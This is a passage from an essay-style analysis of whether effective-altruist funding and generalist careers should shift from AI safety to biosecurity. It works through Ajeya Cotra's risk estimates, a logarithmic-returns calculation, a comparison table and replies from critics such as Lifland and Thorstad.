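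The biorisk money that moved into AI budgets also pays for different work, such as testing whether models are dangerous rather than supplying masks. John complained that most of the few people working on worst-case biology were focused on evaluations and on limiting access to dangerous capabilities. He did not expect the limits to hold, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and he expected evaluations mostly to scare politicians. He thought physical defences were the most likely to work. On that view, moving biorisk work into AI budgets has made biosecurity look better served than it is.

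### Cotra's case for moving to biosecurity

Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the largest funder's grants for technical AI safety, advised that some generalists should move to biosecurity. She put the risk from AI at 20% to 30% and the risk from biology at only 1% to 3%. Her advice is consistent with those estimates because it also depends on how much an extra person or dollar would achieve in each field.

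Under the logarithmic rule, the value of a little more money is the size of the risk times its tractability, divided by current spending. This example assumes that each doubling of spending on either risk reduces it by a tenth. It uses the middle of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, and the 2025 grants of $400 million for AI and $33 million for biology.

- An extra $1 million for biosecurity is 4.3% of a doubling. It removes 0.43% of a 2% risk, which is 0.0086 percentage points.
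- An extra $1 million for AI is 0.36% of a doubling. It removes 0.036% of a 25% risk, which is 0.0090 percentage points.

The table compares an extra dollar spent on biosecurity with an extra dollar spent on AI, and a figure above 1 favours biosecurity. The two are almost equal, although one risk is more than 12 times the other. Whether biosecurity does better depends on which end of her ranges is right and whether its projects are easier.

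| Estimates | AI risk | Biological risk | Equally tractable | Biosecurity twice as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, closest together | 20% | 3% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Cotra, midpoints | 25% | 2% | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| Cotra, furthest apart | 30% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 4 | 8 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Cotra did think biosecurity was easier, and her examples of straightforward work included detecting new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. In January 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* had listed projects, most of which they thought could each cut catastrophic biorisk by about 1% or more. On the assumption used above, a 1% cut costs about $2.4 million at 2025 spending. If the projects cost ten times that, biosecurity is much less tractable than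 the table assumes and AI comes out well ahead. Snyder-Beattie and Alley said they had not investigated the details thoroughly, and their confidence varied widely between projects.

People who replied to Cotra challenged both sides of the comparison. Lifland objected that extinction risk was too narrow a measure and asked about the danger that somebody uses AI to seize power. Anyone who counts such dangers should give AI more weight, and doubling the value of AI work would halve every figure in the table. Cotra answered that people who care about these dangers and are suited to working on them have a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she thought the vast majority of generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, where comparing the risks directly is fair.

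Thorstad, the philosopher who considers Ord's estimates exaggerated, wrote that there was little evidence for any existential risk from biology, and that the scenarios people did describe to him were not very plausible. Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. He would consider them an existential risk if the world were unprepared. More than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, have warned of the danger in *Science*, though their warning is not an estimate of its probability.

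Thorstad's objection is more damaging to the calculation. AI has roughly 12 times as much money, so the neglectedness of biological risk can offset a risk ratio of about 12, but not one in the hundreds. Somebody who agrees with Cotra about AI but thinks the biological risk is 0.01% would value an extra dollar for AI about 200 times as much as one for biological risk.

The calculation also depends on leaving out governments, whose useful spending against the worst outbreaks may be about $1.4 billion a year, more than twice what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. If that spending is included, biosecurity is less neglected than AI safety, and at Cotra's midpoints an extra dollar for biosecurity does only about a thirtieth as much good as one for AI safety. Little of the government money seems likely to help against an engineered germ, but even a tenth of it would be more than four times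 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants. Cotra's claim that biosecurity is "a lot more neglected" holds for the people and money aimed squarely at preventing extinction, but it is doubtful for the field as a whole.

Her advice was about careers, though, and the case is stronger there. According to 80,000 Hours, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Todd estimated in 2019 that roughly 100 effective altruists were working on the worst pandemics. If around 100 people work on them now, an extra person in biosecurity does 0.8 times as much good as one in AI at Cotra's midpoints, assuming they are equally useful in both. Many generalists wouldn't be. John thought that AI was short of specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy, while biosecurity had a plan and money but lacked enterprising people to run projects. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* also describes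 a shortage of commitment, judgement and initiative more than of biological training, but it is partly a recruiting pitch, since its writer's team was offering to fund people. In *julianhazell's quick takes*, julianhazell backed Cotra's advice for "get shit done" generalists, though he admitted, as she did, that he hadn't thought about it deeply.

Suppose a generalist is twice as useful in biosecurity as in AI. The first person to switch from AI to biosecurity then does 1.6 times as much good as before, but each later person does a little less because biosecurity becomes less neglected. On these numbers, the advantage disappears after about 50 people have switched.
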